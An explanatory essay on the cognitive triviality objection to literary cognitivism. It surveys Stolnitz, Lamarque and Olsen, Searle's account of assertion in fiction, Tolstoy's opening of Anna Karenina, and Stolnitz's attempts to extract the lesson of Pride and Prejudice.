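# The cognitive triviality objection to learning moral truths from fiction

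## What the objection says and whom it is aimed at

Many people believe that novels and plays teach their readers how to live. Schools choose set books partly for this reason, and people recommend novels that helped them understand their own marriage or mother. Scholars have claimed further benefits, including keener empathy and a better-trained moral imagination, as Friend (2023) records in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*. The cognitive triviality objection disputes the part of this belief that concerns truth. When readers put into words what a novel has taught them, the objectors say, the result is usually a commonplace, and when it isn't, the novel gives no reason to believe it. The name comes from Jerome Stolnitz's article *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992), published in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*.

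The objection is aimed at literary cognitivism, the view that literature gives readers knowledge or understanding of the real world and that a work is better as literature for doing so. Earley, in *Co-Producing Art's Cognitive Value*, treats the first claim as an "epistemic question" and the second as a "value question". In the moral version of cognitivism, readers learn how people ought to treat one another, or what makes a character good or a life go wrong.

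A person can reject either claim and keep the other. Hardly anyone denies that the *Iliad* sheds light on the habits and customs of the ancient Greeks, to use an example from Conolly and Haydar's *Literature, Knowledge, and Value*. But many people would deny that this makes it a better poem. Someone else might think that teaching an important truth about justice would make a novel better, but that no novel has ever taught one. Either denial is called anti-cognitivism, and Vidmar (2019) points out in *Literature and Truth*, a reply to Stolnitz, that an opponent may also combine them.

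Cognitivism is also a stronger claim than the everyday belief. Gibson (2009), in *Literature and Knowledge*, imagines a student who reads Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue about love, and tells the teacher that it taught him a lot of Attic Greek and some fine metaphors for drunkenness. He has learned something but missed what Plato was trying to convey. People can learn from anything, as a botanist learns about a tree from its leaf, but this does not call for a theory of the cognitive value of leaves. Gibson, himself a cognitivist, concludes that the lesson has to be part of what the work offers. A reader's report of feeling wiser afterwards does not show that the work offered that lesson.

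### Truth, belief and knowledge

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Desdemona is faithful to her husband. This is a truth in a fiction, because it holds in the story although no such woman lived. It is also true of real people that jealousy can destroy what they hold most dear. A reader who claims to have learned this from the play is claiming a truth through fiction. The objection concerns only truths through fiction, since nobody doubts that a careful reader can find out whether Desdemona was faithful.

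To believe something is to take it to be true, and beliefs can be false, as Othello's belief about his wife is. Knowledge requires a true belief that is also warranted, for example by evidence or the word of a reliable source. A gambler who feels certain on a hunch that a horse will win does not know that it will, even if he turns out to be right. Philosophers have argued for decades over exactly what knowledge requires, but the dispute over fiction does not depend on the details. Gibson (2008), in *Cognitivism and the Arts*, compares a T-shirt that bears the slogan "Golfers Make Better Lovers" with a scientific study that reaches the same conclusion. Only the study provides support for the claim, and the sceptic suspects that novels, like the T-shirt, provide none for theirs.

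Assertion is putting a statement forward as true and taking responsibility for its truth. A witness who tells a court that a car was red is responsible for the error if the car was blue, while an actor playing a witness can say the same words without that responsibility. Many details in novels, such as street names and weather, happen to fit the real world, but Gibson reports the sceptics' view that such truths go "unclaimed". A stage set may look exactly like a street in SoHo without informing the audience about SoHo. Whether novelists ever step outside the story to assert something is disputed.

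### Stolnitz's comparison

The dispute goes back to the ancient Greeks. According to Gracyk's *The Cognitive Dimension*, Plato accused the poets of pronouncing on the gods and on warfare, and held that art damages people's understanding of the world. Aristotle was more hopeful, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and knowledge* (2021) counts him as an early cognitivist. Stolnitz is a sceptic too, but while Plato worried that poetry misled people, Stolnitz thinks art has had little effect on society or the course of history, and hopes that art's triviality as a source of knowledge will help to explain why.

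Stolnitz's article begins by comparing "artistic truth" with kinds of truth that people recognise more easily. Scientists have a fairly clear method, or at least a shared conception of one to argue about, and they use it to discover truths about what he calls "the great world", meaning the world outside the laboratory or the book. His example is the inverse square law. He cites falling infant mortality and longer lives as evidence that science discovers truths about this world, and he thinks a philosopher's doubts have little force against that evidence. Historians work less tidily, with documents and artefacts and a lot of bias, but they have established that Caesar was assassinated in 44 BC. People need no method to learn everyday truths, such as that summer is warmer than winter, because they learn them from experience.

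Stolnitz relaxes the standard again for religion. Believers appeal to revelation or to the authority of priests, and there is serious doubt whether what they believe is true. But even a materialist who rejects the sentence "Man is the creature of God" can tell at once that it is a religious claim. Having dropped the demand for a method and then for agreed results, Stolnitz now requires only that we can recognise a truth-claim of the relevant kind, and he finds that art fails even this test. Examples of scientific and historical truth come to mind immediately, but no clear example of an artistic truth does.

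Stolnitz then points out that critics and philosophers often speak of artistic truth but much less often of artistic knowledge. This is odd, because a truth that someone has established and accepted is knowledge. There are religious believers, and there are people who trust or distrust the findings of science and history. But "we have never heard of artistic believers", Stolnitz writes, and he asks what they would believe if they existed. Many people say that they believe in art, but they mean that they esteem it highly or take it very seriously.

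This last argument is weaker than it looks, because it leaves everyday truth out of the comparison when it turns to believers. Nobody has heard of "everyday believers" either, although people know everyday truths, such as that summer is warmer than winter. The absence of a label may show only that art, like ordinary experience, is not a doctrine. Vidmar makes a similar point about the missing examples with an analogy from the American philosopher Noël Carroll. Readers learn many things from newspapers, but nobody has or needs a conception of "newspaper truth". On this view, a literary truth is any truth that a reader gets from literature, and it may belong to psychology, history or ethics.

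Stolnitz agrees that none of art's truths are peculiar to art, but he takes this as a sign of poverty, while Vidmar takes it as a sign of range. The comparison does count against people who think that art has access to a special kind of truth that science and common sense can't reach. It is a much weaker objection to the view that novels convey ordinary moral truths well. Against that view, Stolnitz needs his further charge that these ordinary truths are hardly worth having. He concludes, in a passage Vidmar quotes at length, that artistic truths are "preponderantly, distinctly banal". Art offers no way of confirming them, and they do not add up to a body of knowledge. They can also contradict one another without anyone minding. If one great novel suggests that suffering ennobles people and another that it coarsens them, no critic feels obliged to find out which is right, whereas a similar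 conflict between two physical theories would be a problem.

Stolnitz doubts that what we get from works of art counts as knowledge, or that it would be of much use to anyone if it did. He does not deny that these works contain truths. He also leaves room for exceptions, since he says that an artistic truth only "rarely" marks a genuine advance in knowledge.

### Lamarque and Olsen's different target

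Two years later the philosopher Peter Lamarque and the literary theorist Stein Haugom Olsen published *Truth, Fiction, and Literature*. Their "no-truth theory" is mostly about how works are read and judged as literature, although its name makes it sound like a more extreme version of Stolnitz's position. In *The Trouble with Truth*, Novitz quotes their thesis that truth "has no central or ineliminable role in critical practice", by which they mean this kind of reading and judging. In their view, critics can do it well without asking whether what a novel suggests about life is true.

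Lamarque explained the label in an interview with Cools and Verheyen (2019), *Literature and the Nugget of Knowledge*. The philosopher R. K. Elliott had used the phrase for a view he was attacking, and Lamarque and Olsen, "rather cheekily", decided to defend that view. Lamarque said it would be "absurd to deny" that readers pick up facts from novels about places, periods and styles of dress. He also does not deny that the great Russian novels or Shakespeare's tragedies explore deep matters of human conduct. But he rejects the idea that people value these works because truths can be extracted from them. As Gaut's review of the book (1996) summarises the view, someone who reads a text as literature expects humanly interesting content in a complex and coherent form, and the content does not have to be true.

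Cools and Verheyen (2019), in *The Cognitive Value of Literary Fiction*, group Stolnitz and Lamarque together as "no-truth theorists". The grouping is partly fair, since neither thinks that truth is what makes literature good. According to Vidmar, Stolnitz defends the value of art through its formal features, so he is no more contemptuous of novels than Lamarque is. But his article attacks the claim about learning, while Lamarque and Olsen attack the claim about value, so the two arguments need different replies. If a cognitivist produced a moral truth that was neither banal nor unsupported, and showed that readers had learned it from a novel, Stolnitz would have to count it as one of his rare exceptions, and enough such cases would defeat his argument. Lamarque and Olsen could accept every case and still ask what it had to do with the novel's being good.

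The division is not perfectly clean, because Lamarque also appeals to banality. He writes that the question cognitivists "dread most" is which nontrivial truths they have learned from works of art, and that the best they can offer is usually "generalities of numbingly banal kind". Conolly and Haydar quote these lines as their main statement of the triviality objection. But the two sceptics draw different conclusions from the same observation. Stolnitz takes it to show how little art can contribute to knowledge. On the no-truth theory, the dullness of the extracted sentences is not a flaw in the novels, because supplying such sentences was never the novelist's job.

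### Banality, evidence and argument

Carroll, who defends moral learning from literature, sorted the sceptics' case into three arguments in "The Wheel of Virtue", an article of 2002 in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*:

- The banality argument: the general truths found in fiction are ones its readers already know, so readers do not learn them from it.
- The no-evidence argument: an invented story cannot support a claim about the real world, so a reader who comes to believe the claim has no warrant for it.
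- The no-argument argument: neither literary works nor their critics argue for the general claims that the works contain, as one would expect them to do if the truth of those claims mattered.

The banality argument is in some tension with the no-evidence argument, because the first grants that the lesson is true, and even that readers know it, while the second treats the same lesson as unsupported. A sceptic can hold both by separating evidence from life from evidence in the novel. Suppose the lesson is that people who live for money end up lonely. A reader who already knew this had evidence from life, and the novel added nothing. A reader who did not know it has met only one lonely miser, whom the author made up. The novel has taught nothing in either case, and the two arguments are stronger together than apart. A cognitivist has to show either that people can learn something from a truth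 they already know or that invention can give grounds for belief.

The no-argument argument is the observation that critics argue at length about what a novel's theme is, but seldom about whether the theme is true of the world. It bears on the value of literature as well as on learning, and it suits Lamarque and Olsen better than Stolnitz.

The objection is strongest against people who think that fiction teaches truths one could write down. Many cognitivists now say they never meant that. Vidmar complains that Stolnitz treats truth as the only thing worth getting from inquiry, when a reader may instead gain a better grasp of something familiar or more practice in judging people. Earley gives the example of the critic Stephen Greenblatt, who used *Richard III* to think about the 2016 American election. Greenblatt found in the play a range of people who help a tyrant to power, each for a different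 motive, but he had to work out the modern application himself. Gibson doubts that such cases help cognitivism, since the reader seems to produce the insight alone. Earley replies that artist and audience produce it together and share the credit. Either way, this defence differs from the ordinary belief that readers can learn something true about how to live from a novel.

More recently, the philosopher Gregory Currie has questioned whether readers change at all. Vidmar Jovanović (2025), in *Exploring transmission*, describes Currie's 2020 demand that cognitivists produce empirical evidence or give up their theory, and counters with the example of *Philadelphia*, a film whose hero is a gay man with HIV and a loving member of his family. On the cognitivist account, some viewers left the cinema less prejudiced. If so, the banality argument fails for them, because they had not already accepted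 the moral worth of gay people, even if other viewers had. The no-evidence argument still applies, since the hero is fictional. Currie would also ask whether anyone had checked what those viewers believed before and after the film.

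## The first sentence of Anna Karenina: does a novelist assert anything?

Leo Tolstoy's novel *Anna Karenina* opens with a general claim: "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way." The story starts only after this, with the Oblonsky household in confusion because Dolly has discovered her husband's affair with a former governess. Tolstoy made up the Oblonskys, but the opening sentence seems to be about real families. If novelists ever tell readers something about life in their own voice, Tolstoy seems to do it here.

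Some philosophers deny that novelists assert anything in their novels. This matters to the no-evidence argument because warrant often comes from another person's word. People know where they were born, for example, because their parents told them. A reader might be able to learn from Tolstoy in the same way that his first sentence is true, but only if he puts it forward as true.

### Sidney's poet and Frege's actor

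The Elizabethan poet Sir Philip Sidney gave the best-known denial that fiction writers assert anything in his *Defence of Poesy* (1595). He was answering the charge that poetry is "the mother of lies". To lie, he writes, is to affirm as true something that is false, and the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lies" (Poetry Foundation text). Astronomers, physicians and historians, he argues, affirm a great deal and can hardly avoid falsehoods. Even a child who sees "Thebes" written on a door on the stage does not believe that it is Thebes. By "poet" Sidney means any maker of fictions, whether or not they write verse.

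Sidney still thought that poets taught moral doctrine far better than historians and almost as well as philosophers, and that they were better than philosophers at moving people. He wrote that the poet's business is to tell us "what should or should not be", which seems hard to do without affirming something. A poet who held up cruelty as admirable would be wrong about what should be, even if nobody took his characters for real people. Sidney's defence works for invented people and events, such as the Oblonskys and their quarrel, but it does not obviously extend to a novelist's general claim about families.

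In an essay of 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the sense of a sentence, which is the thought it expresses, from its reference, which is its truth or falsity. We can understand the sentence in which Odysseus is set ashore at Ithaca while asleep, but if Odysseus never existed, it is neither true nor false. Tolstoy's opening sentence names no fictional character, so it is closer to another of Frege's examples, an actor who says on stage that 5 is a prime number. The statement is true, but the words lack their "usual force" because the actor is not asserting them.

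Frege never worked these remarks into a theory. Lalić, in *In Dialogue with Frege*, finds three positions in them: that thoughts in fiction need not be true or false, that they are never either, and that readers of fiction are not interested in which they are. The second position oddly implies that Tolstoy's sentence would express the same thought in a letter to a friend as in the novel, but that the thought would be true or false only in the letter. It seems simpler to say that the thought is true or false wherever it occurs, and that in a novel or on a stage nobody vouches for it.

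In their no-truth theory, Lamarque and Olsen draw mainly on Frege's remark about readers' interest. Frege wrote that the question of truth would make us "abandon aesthetic delight" for a scientific attitude. Lamarque and Olsen soften this by granting that an interest in truth is sometimes an appropriate response to fiction, though not the primary one. Lalić thinks this concession is hard to reconcile with their sharp division between literature and science.

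### Searle's pretended assertions

What does a novelist do, if not assert? Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, answered by comparing a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer potters in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. Shanahan reported that a group of government officials had rejected an idea of President Nixon's. In asserting this she became answerable to four rules:

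- She commits herself to the truth of what she writes.
- She must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not be obviously true already to both her and her readers.
- She commits herself to believing it.

None of these rules applies to Murdoch. If no such officer lived, she has not made a mistake, and nobody would call her insincere for not believing in him. Yet her words have their ordinary meanings, since otherwise readers would have to relearn English to read novels. Searle explains that Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without intending to deceive, as someone might pretend to be Nixon in charades. She really writes the sentences, just as a child who pretends to drive a parked car really turns the steering wheel. But author and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments. The wording alone can't show whether a text is fiction, because that depends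 on what the author intends.

Searle says that most of a novelist's sentences are pretended assertions but a few are real ones, and his example of a real one is Tolstoy's opening. He calls it "a genuine assertion" that is "part of the novel but not part of the fictional story". Vladimir Nabokov begins his novel *Ada* by deliberately misquoting Tolstoy, saying that happy families are dissimilar and unhappy ones alike. Searle takes Nabokov to be contradicting Tolstoy as well as making fun of him.

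Elsewhere in the article, Searle proposes a test that supports this reading of the sentence, though he doesn't argue for the reading himself. We can find out what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle has made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes goes from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but not if Dr Watson never existed. Similarly, a reader who has known several happy families, no two of them alike, may well say that Tolstoy was wrong, but she would never say so on learning that the Oblonskys never existed. The test isn't conclusive, because she might mean only that the sentence is false, just as people in a theatre can disagree with a line without blaming the playwright for it.

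La Rochefoucauld's maxims about vanity and self-love are clearly assertions, though nobody expects him to produce evidence for them. So it doesn't count against Searle that nobody expects Tolstoy to produce evidence about families. Searle's rule against stating the obvious matters more here, because it gives the banality argument a place in his theory. If everyone already knows the lesson of a novel, an author who asserts it has made a defective assertion, one that is true but pointless. Tolstoy's sentence is not defective in this way, since plenty of readers doubt it.

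### The fictive stance

Lamarque and Olsen also define fiction by the author's intentions, but they focus on what the author wants readers to do. Their model is the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication. When a man warns a driver that the bridge ahead is closed, he intends her to believe it, and to believe it partly because she recognises that he wants her to. Lamarque and Olsen keep this structure but replace belief with make-believe.

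Tolstoy writes his sentences about the Oblonskys intending readers to adopt the fictive stance towards those sentences. A reader who adopts it grasps what the sentences mean and makes believe that they are true and that the names in them stand for real people. She does this partly because she recognises that Tolstoy intended it, and he intends this to be common ground between them. The requirement of recognition excludes some cases that resemble fiction. A police report is not fiction even if a bored clerk reads it as a thriller, because the officer who wrote it had no such intention. A swindler's tale about his sick daughter is not fiction either, because he wants his victim to believe in her.

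Several critics of such theories, including Carroll, have objected that a reader cannot make believe what she already believes, yet novels are full of things that readers know to be true. The objection succeeds only if making believe excludes believing, but children can pretend to be in a kitchen while they are in one. Wolstenholme (2008), in *The problem of the fictive stance*, objects instead that satire requires readers to bring truths about the real world to the plot. Someone who makes believe that pigs have taken over a farm and never thinks of the Soviet Union has missed most of *Animal Farm*. So reading a novel must involve more than the fictive stance, but Lamarque and Olsen can accept that, given their concession about truth.

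So the fictive stance does not by itself prevent a novelist from asserting things. Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, lists Lamarque and Olsen with Searle among the philosophers who regard many works of fiction as patchworks of make-believe and real assertion. Lamarque and Olsen's objection to Searle's treatment of Tolstoy's sentence rests instead on their view of what such sentences do in a novel.

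### A theme or a claim?

Mikkonen (2009), in *Assertions in Literary Fiction*, quotes their view that reading the opening of *Anna Karenina* as a truth-claim is "patently inadequate, even naïve, from the literary point of view". They think the sentence is an "initial characterization of a theme" that gives focus and interest to the story, and that it has hardly anything to do with making readers believe something about families. They call it an explicit thematic statement because the author has written it into the work, unlike an implicit one, which readers formulate for themselves.

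The novel supports them to some extent. The opening invites a reader to compare the Oblonskys' patched-up marriage with Anna's marriage to Karenin, and both with Levin's marriage to Kitty. Levin has what ought to be a happy family, yet near the end he is so close to suicide that he hides a rope from himself. His happiness does not look much like anyone else's. These contrasts develop the first sentence if it introduces a theme, but they make it harder to accept if Tolstoy was flatly asserting that happy families are all alike.

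Other general remarks in fiction characterise a speaker. When Jaques says in *As You Like It* that all the world's a stage, the audience learns something about Jaques, and Lamarque argues that we can't tell whether Shakespeare wanted anyone to accept the remark as true. Lamarque treats a philosophical statement by Bradley Pearson, the narrator of Murdoch's *The Black Prince*, as ironic, and as a source of concepts for thinking about the novel as a whole. This kind of reading is convincing when the speaker has a name and a temperament. The narrator of *Anna Karenina* has neither, so in Tolstoy's case the argument has to rest almost entirely on the appeal to theme.

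The philosopher M. W. Rowe, as Mikkonen reports, replies that if Tolstoy had only wanted to announce a theme, he would not have needed a sentence about all families. Novelists use the universal form, Rowe argues, to show which parts of their characters' behaviour are peculiar to those characters and which are typical of people generally. He also claims that a general sentence in a novel is asserted unless there is some special reason to think otherwise. That is too strong, since the words "a novel" on the cover may be such a reason. But his first point stands, and Lamarque and Olsen have not shown that a sentence introducing a theme cannot also be an assertion. A barrister who begins her speech with "Every family has its secrets" introduces the theme of her case and also says something she expects the jury to accept.

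### From no assertion to no learning

Suppose, though, that Tolstoy asserts nothing. What would follow for his readers? Huemer (2019), in *Engaging with works of Fiction*, includes in the anti-cognitivist challenge the point that authors do not affirm the propositions in their fictions. The argument from that point runs as follows:

1. The author of a work of fiction asserts nothing in it.
2. An author who asserts nothing does not vouch for the truth of anything.
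3. A reader can learn something by being told it only if someone vouches for its truth.
4. Therefore, a reader can learn nothing from a work of fiction by being told it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a cognitivist who dislikes it has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion does little harm to cognitivism.

Searle rejects premise 1, and so does the philosopher Kathleen Stock. According to Stokke, she holds that every statement in a work of fiction invites readers to imagine something, and that some of these statements are also assertions. She and Currie look for statements that are not just accidentally true, meaning that the author would have written something different if the facts had been different. A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* gives 1884 as the year in which the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, broke away from an earlier fellowship. Byatt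 followed the historical evidence, and would have written 1885 if the evidence had pointed to that year. This is harder to say of Tolstoy's sentence, because he had no record of happy families to consult.

Mikkonen's theory fits Tolstoy's sentence better. Mikkonen holds that even the first sentence of a novel belongs to the story and its narrator, but that some sentences have a "double reference". The author invites readers to imagine such a sentence as a description of the fictional world and also to assess it, or something it conveys, as a claim about the real one. One of his examples comes from Jorge Luis Borges, whose narrator credits Pierre Menard with enriching the art of reading through deliberate anachronism. Menard never existed, so the sentence is false if taken literally, but Borges uses it to suggest that a work's historical background helps determine its meaning. There is no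 general rule for spotting these double claims, so readers have to rely on the tone and design of the work and on what they know of the author's opinions.

This improves on Searle, who has to treat Tolstoy's first sentence as outside the story to count it as an assertion. But Mikkonen also concedes that readers do not usually hold authors responsible for such claims, and that literary fictions do not warrant belief. An assertion is worth relying on largely because the speaker is responsible for it. If Mikkonen is right, premise 1 is false, but readers still do not have Tolstoy's guarantee that happy families are alike, so the conclusion still stands.

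Premise 2 is weaker, because people often vouch for things they have not asserted. Stokke gives the example of someone who, when a friend asks about a colleague's new book, replies, "I like the cover." The speaker has asserted nothing about the rest of the book but has made his opinion of it clear. García-Carpintero (2016), in *Relatar l'esdevingut com a invenció*, argues that novelists can do the same. He thinks rules govern speech acts, so that an assertion is correct only if it is true, and a piece of fiction-making is correct only if it invites interesting imaginings. But a speaker can perform one act by performing another, as when people make a point by asking a rhetorical question.

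García-Carpintero's main example is Ian McEwan's *Atonement*. Briony, a novelist, asks how a novelist can ever achieve atonement when she has absolute power over what happens and there is nobody outside her imagination to forgive her. García-Carpintero finds in this passage the philosophical thesis that the objects in fiction are mere products of the author's imagination. He thinks McEwan is also suggesting this thesis, "or at least" proposing it for our consideration, which would not require McEwan to vouch for it.

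Even philosophers who accept premise 1 can reject premise 2. Marsili (2022), in *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth*, denies that fictions can contain assertions but argues that they can indirectly communicate that what they recount is true. Voltolini (2021) explains the general lessons of literature as conversational implicatures, things a speaker conveys without saying them, like the low opinion of the colleague's book. Searle remarks that almost every important work of fiction conveys a message that is not in the text, and he admits that nobody has a general theory of how this happens. The lack of a theory matters more for an eight-hundred-page novel than for a remark about a book cover. Tolstoy opened *Anna Karenina* with a biblical epigraph about vengeance, and readers still disagree about whether he condemns Anna, so they can hardly take his word for it.

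Even if all its premises were true, the argument would also not rule out using an unasserted sentence to learn something from one's own evidence. A woman might say to her friend, "Suppose your brother is jealous of you." She asserts nothing, and she may not even believe it. But the friend sees at once that it would explain twenty years of odd remarks, and after some thought and a few questions she comes to know that it is true. This is consistent with Premise 3, because the friend did not take anyone's word for it and her evidence was her own. In the same way, a reader can test Tolstoy's sentence against the families she has known.

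### Taking a novelist's word

The most recent work suggests that the question of assertion matters less than Searle thought. Stokke argues that readers cannot simply take a novelist's word even where the novelist does assert something. He relies on the idea of a defeater, a consideration that removes a person's justification for a belief. Novelists make up a great deal, even about historical figures, as in *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*. So someone who reads Byatt's sentence about the Fabians and has no other evidence is not justified in believing the date, although it is correct and Byatt had done her research. Most of her readers do have other evidence, since they know that the Fabians existed and that the book is a historical novel, and this restores their justification. Stokke points out that with ordinary testimony, by contrast, the mere fact that someone told us something is no reason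 to doubt it.

Stokke's principle applies to any statement in a work of fiction, including Tolstoy's opening, but his reason for it fits that sentence less well. The fact that Tolstoy invented the Oblonskys doesn't mean he invented his opinion of families. He might have, since a novelist may choose a first sentence because it is striking, and a reader who has only the novel to go on can't rule this out. Stokke leaves open what to say about lessons that no sentence of a work states, such as the lesson of *A Christmas Carol* that greed leads to unhappiness.

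Levy (2025), in an undergraduate thesis, replies that Stokke's defeater defeats factual claims but not moral truths, and that literature can give moral knowledge of the same kind as direct testimony. Moral truths are plausibly different here, since a reader who thinks through the claim that it is wrong to humiliate a servant can see that it is true, whether or not the author made up the servant. But then she is relying on her own judgement, and it is hard to see why we should still compare her knowledge to testimony. Nemec (2025), in *I Understand the Story*, avoids the difficulty by arguing that fiction contributes more to understanding than to a stock of facts. The argument from no assertion has little force against that view, since people rarely come to understand something just by taking another person's word for it.

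If novelists assert nothing, Sidney was right that they cannot lie. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* (Marsili 2024) defends that conclusion but adds that they can mislead. If they assert nothing, a reader also could not defend her belief that happy families are all alike by saying that Tolstoy told her so. That would be a real loss for dates and street names, but it is a smaller loss than it seems for claims about how people live or ought to live. Had Tolstoy published the same sentence in an essay and taken full responsibility for it, a sensible reader would still have wanted some reason to believe it. The no-assertion claim therefore leaves open whether readers can learn moral truths from novels, but it means that their warrant must come from what the author indirectly conveys, from the story, or from what they already know, rather than from the author's direct word.

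## Pride and Prejudice: what is left when the lesson is taken out of the novel

We have to state a novel's lesson before we can ask whether the novel gives readers reason to believe it. Stolnitz tried to state the lesson of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) and found that every version he wrote either didn't apply to the real world or left out what was particular to the novel.

Elizabeth Bennet is the second of five daughters of a Hertfordshire gentleman whose estate will pass to a male cousin when he dies. At a ball she overhears the rich Mr Darcy decline to dance with her because she isn't handsome enough to tempt him. She concludes that he is insufferable, so she readily believes Wickham, a charming militia officer who says that Darcy cheated him of a post in the Church. Meanwhile Darcy falls in love with her and proposes, but he dwells on how far beneath him her family is, and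 she refuses. The next day he hands her a letter that explains what Wickham really did, and she sees that she has misjudged both men. They marry some months later.

### The Hertfordshire sentence and the general sentence

Stolnitz first tries to state the novel's lesson as the claim that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice separate "two attractive people living in Hertfordshire in Regency England". He rejects this because it only summarises the plot. The claim is true in the fiction, and it might also be true of the actual county, since some couple there probably fitted the description, but the evidence for that would be in parish letters, not in Austen's novel.

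Stolnitz's next attempt is more general: "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart." This is at least about real people. But in a passage that Vidmar quotes, he says that to get it he had to give up the manners and morals that influenced what the hero and heroine say and do. Their motives also respond to other characters, who are equally fictional. These are serious losses. A young woman in Elizabeth's position could hardly call on Darcy to ask whether Wickham's story was true, and a daughter with little money took a large risk when she refused a man with ten thousand pounds a year. Among people who could simply have talked to each other, the same pride and prejudice might not have lasted long. Conolly and Haydar report that Stolnitz calls the general sentence "pitifully meager".

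The dilemma applies to any lesson from any novel. If the lesson depends on the invented people and their setting, it is true only in the story. If it doesn't, it may be true of the real world, but a person could know it without the novel, and any value it has does not come from the novel.

Much depends on what "owed" means here, because a reader might owe the discovery of a general lesson to Elizabeth and Darcy even though the lesson does not mention them. Similarly, a class can learn from a triangle drawn on the board during a proof, even though the theorem does not mention that triangle. Stolnitz could answer that the class also had a proof, which works for every triangle because it uses nothing peculiar to the one on the board, whereas Austen has proved nothing about couples. That is a fair answer, but it is the no-evidence argument, which the dilemma did not seem to need.

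Stolnitz also overlooks claims that fall between his two sentences in generality, such as "People who pride themselves on reading character are easily fooled by flattery and unfair to anyone who slights them." This claim omits Hertfordshire but still captures much of how Elizabeth judges Wickham and Darcy. It is also more accurate than his general sentence, which fits the first half of the book but doesn't account for the marriage at the end.

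### All, most, some or may

General sentences of this kind sound informative partly because they do not say how many people they cover. Stolnitz asks whether they refer to "all or most or few" of the real people they seem to describe, and how anyone could know, since "the drama or novel will not tell us". Vidmar discusses this as the problem of quantification. The lesson about pride and prejudice fares differently with each word:

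| Version | Is it true? | Does the story help to settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| *All* proud and prejudiced couples stay apart. | No. | One real exception refutes it, and even Elizabeth and Darcy marry. |
| *Most* of them stay apart. | Nobody knows without a survey. | No. Austen could have written the same story whether the figure was 10 or 90 per cent. |
| *Some* of them stay apart. | Yes, trivially. | Hardly. Most adults could name such a couple. |
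| They *may* stay apart. | Yes, and this says even less. | No. It follows from "some", because whatever happens can happen. |

The version with "most" is the one most worth knowing, but a story about one couple has no bearing on it. The other couples in the book don't help much either, because Austen chose how many to include and how each would fare. Critics sometimes praise a work for its "universality", but Stolnitz thinks this praise usually assumes an answer to his question or makes the question less clear.

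Even a quantifier in the author's own words may not settle what a novel is claiming. First Things' *Communal Judgment, Communal Argument*, which draws on an article by the critic William Deresiewicz, points out that Austen opens with an aphorism rather than with her heroine. She calls it a truth "universally acknowledged" that a rich single man "must be in want of a wife". Few readers take the "universally" or the "must" at face value, since the people who acknowledge this truth are neighbours with daughters to marry off. Yet by the last chapter, the two rich single men who came to the district have both found wives.

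Stolnitz raises a parallel question about Greek tragedy. In Sophocles' plays, men such as Ajax and Creon fall after showing hubris, or overbearing arrogance. Stolnitz asks whether the lesson is that hubris must destroy a great man or only that it may, and whether this applies to all great men or only some. It is false that hubris must destroy all great men, since the Roman dictator Sulla ordered the deaths of thousands of fellow citizens, took the name "the Fortunate" and died in retirement. The weakest version, that hubris may destroy some great men, is true, but the same can be said of almost any fault.

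Stolnitz's sentence about hubris also breaks off after the word "who", before specifying which great men are in danger. A critic could complete it with men who refuse good advice, have only just come to power and have condemned a niece to death. Each addition makes the sentence easier to believe but applicable to fewer people, until it applies only to Creon. By then the sentence is a summary of *Antigone* and has the same defect as the Hertfordshire sentence.

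Although the dispute is about moral learning, neither of Stolnitz's sentences about Elizabeth and Darcy is a moral claim. They state what pride does, not what anybody ought to do about it. A moral lesson from the same chapters might be that nobody should condemn a man on his enemy's word without hearing his side. Counting couples is irrelevant to this lesson, because it would still be right if most people ignored it. A reader could ask whether the duty always holds or only when there is time to enquire, but would not need a survey to think about that. The banality argument is a greater threat, since most of Austen's readers presumably accepted the lesson before they opened the book. *Oedipus the King* is the better case for testing that argument.

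### Explanations and hypotheses

Vidmar thinks Stolnitz extracted the wrong thing. In her view, a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* comes to understand how pride and prejudice might help keep people apart. Prejudice blinds people to how things are, and pride stops them from reflecting on their mistakes.

This reply makes the choice between "all" and "most" less pressing, because someone can explain how a thing happens without saying how often. A doctor can explain how a blood clot causes a stroke without knowing what proportion of clots do so. Readers can also check Vidmar's explanation against the novel and improve on it. Elizabeth remarks early on that she could forgive Darcy's pride if he had not mortified hers. After reading his letter, she blames herself for having been "pleased with the preference of one, and offended by the neglect of the other". So her pride produces her prejudice as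 well as protecting it. This thought is more specific and less familiar than the general sentence, and it comes from details that Stolnitz's paraphrase leaves out. Austen's details cannot establish whether prejudice in real people ever arises this way. The case of *Bleak House* bears on whether any invented story could.

Vidmar also means more by understanding than having a good explanation. *On Literary Cognitivism from the Perspective of Difference between Literature and Philosophy* describes someone who understands a moral principle as able to apply it, and to act on it, in relevantly similar situations. A reader who agrees that first impressions mislead but still falls for a charming officer would know the principle without understanding it. The distinction is sensible, but it makes Vidmar's claim harder to confirm, since nobody can tell from the novel whether Austen's readers apply such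 principles any better than other people do.

Vidmar also sets out another answer to the problem of quantification, which is that novels offer hypotheses. On this view, Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* suggests what a woman in a situation like Emma Bovary's might do, rather than teaching that an unhappy wife will take lovers. The reader adds this to the possibilities she draws on to understand people. A claim about what "might" happen can be as trivial as one about what "may" happen, depending on how much detail it gives. It is trivial that pride may keep people apart. It is much less trivial that a woman's low opinion of a man's character may rest almost entirely on one remark he made at a dance, and that she may take this opinion for shrewd judgement. Someone who has detested a colleague since their first meeting could use this hypothesis to re-examine their own opinion.

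A hypothesis is not yet knowledge, though. The reader has to test it, and because a novel suggests many hypotheses, she also has to choose which ones to test. *Pride and Prejudice* suggests that a charming man may be a liar, but it equally suggests that a rich man who insults a woman may be secretly noble and in love with her, an idea some readers would be better off without. The reply from hypotheses therefore explains how novels could be useful to someone who already has fairly good judgement, but anyone who gives it concedes to Stolnitz that the novel does not supply the truth.

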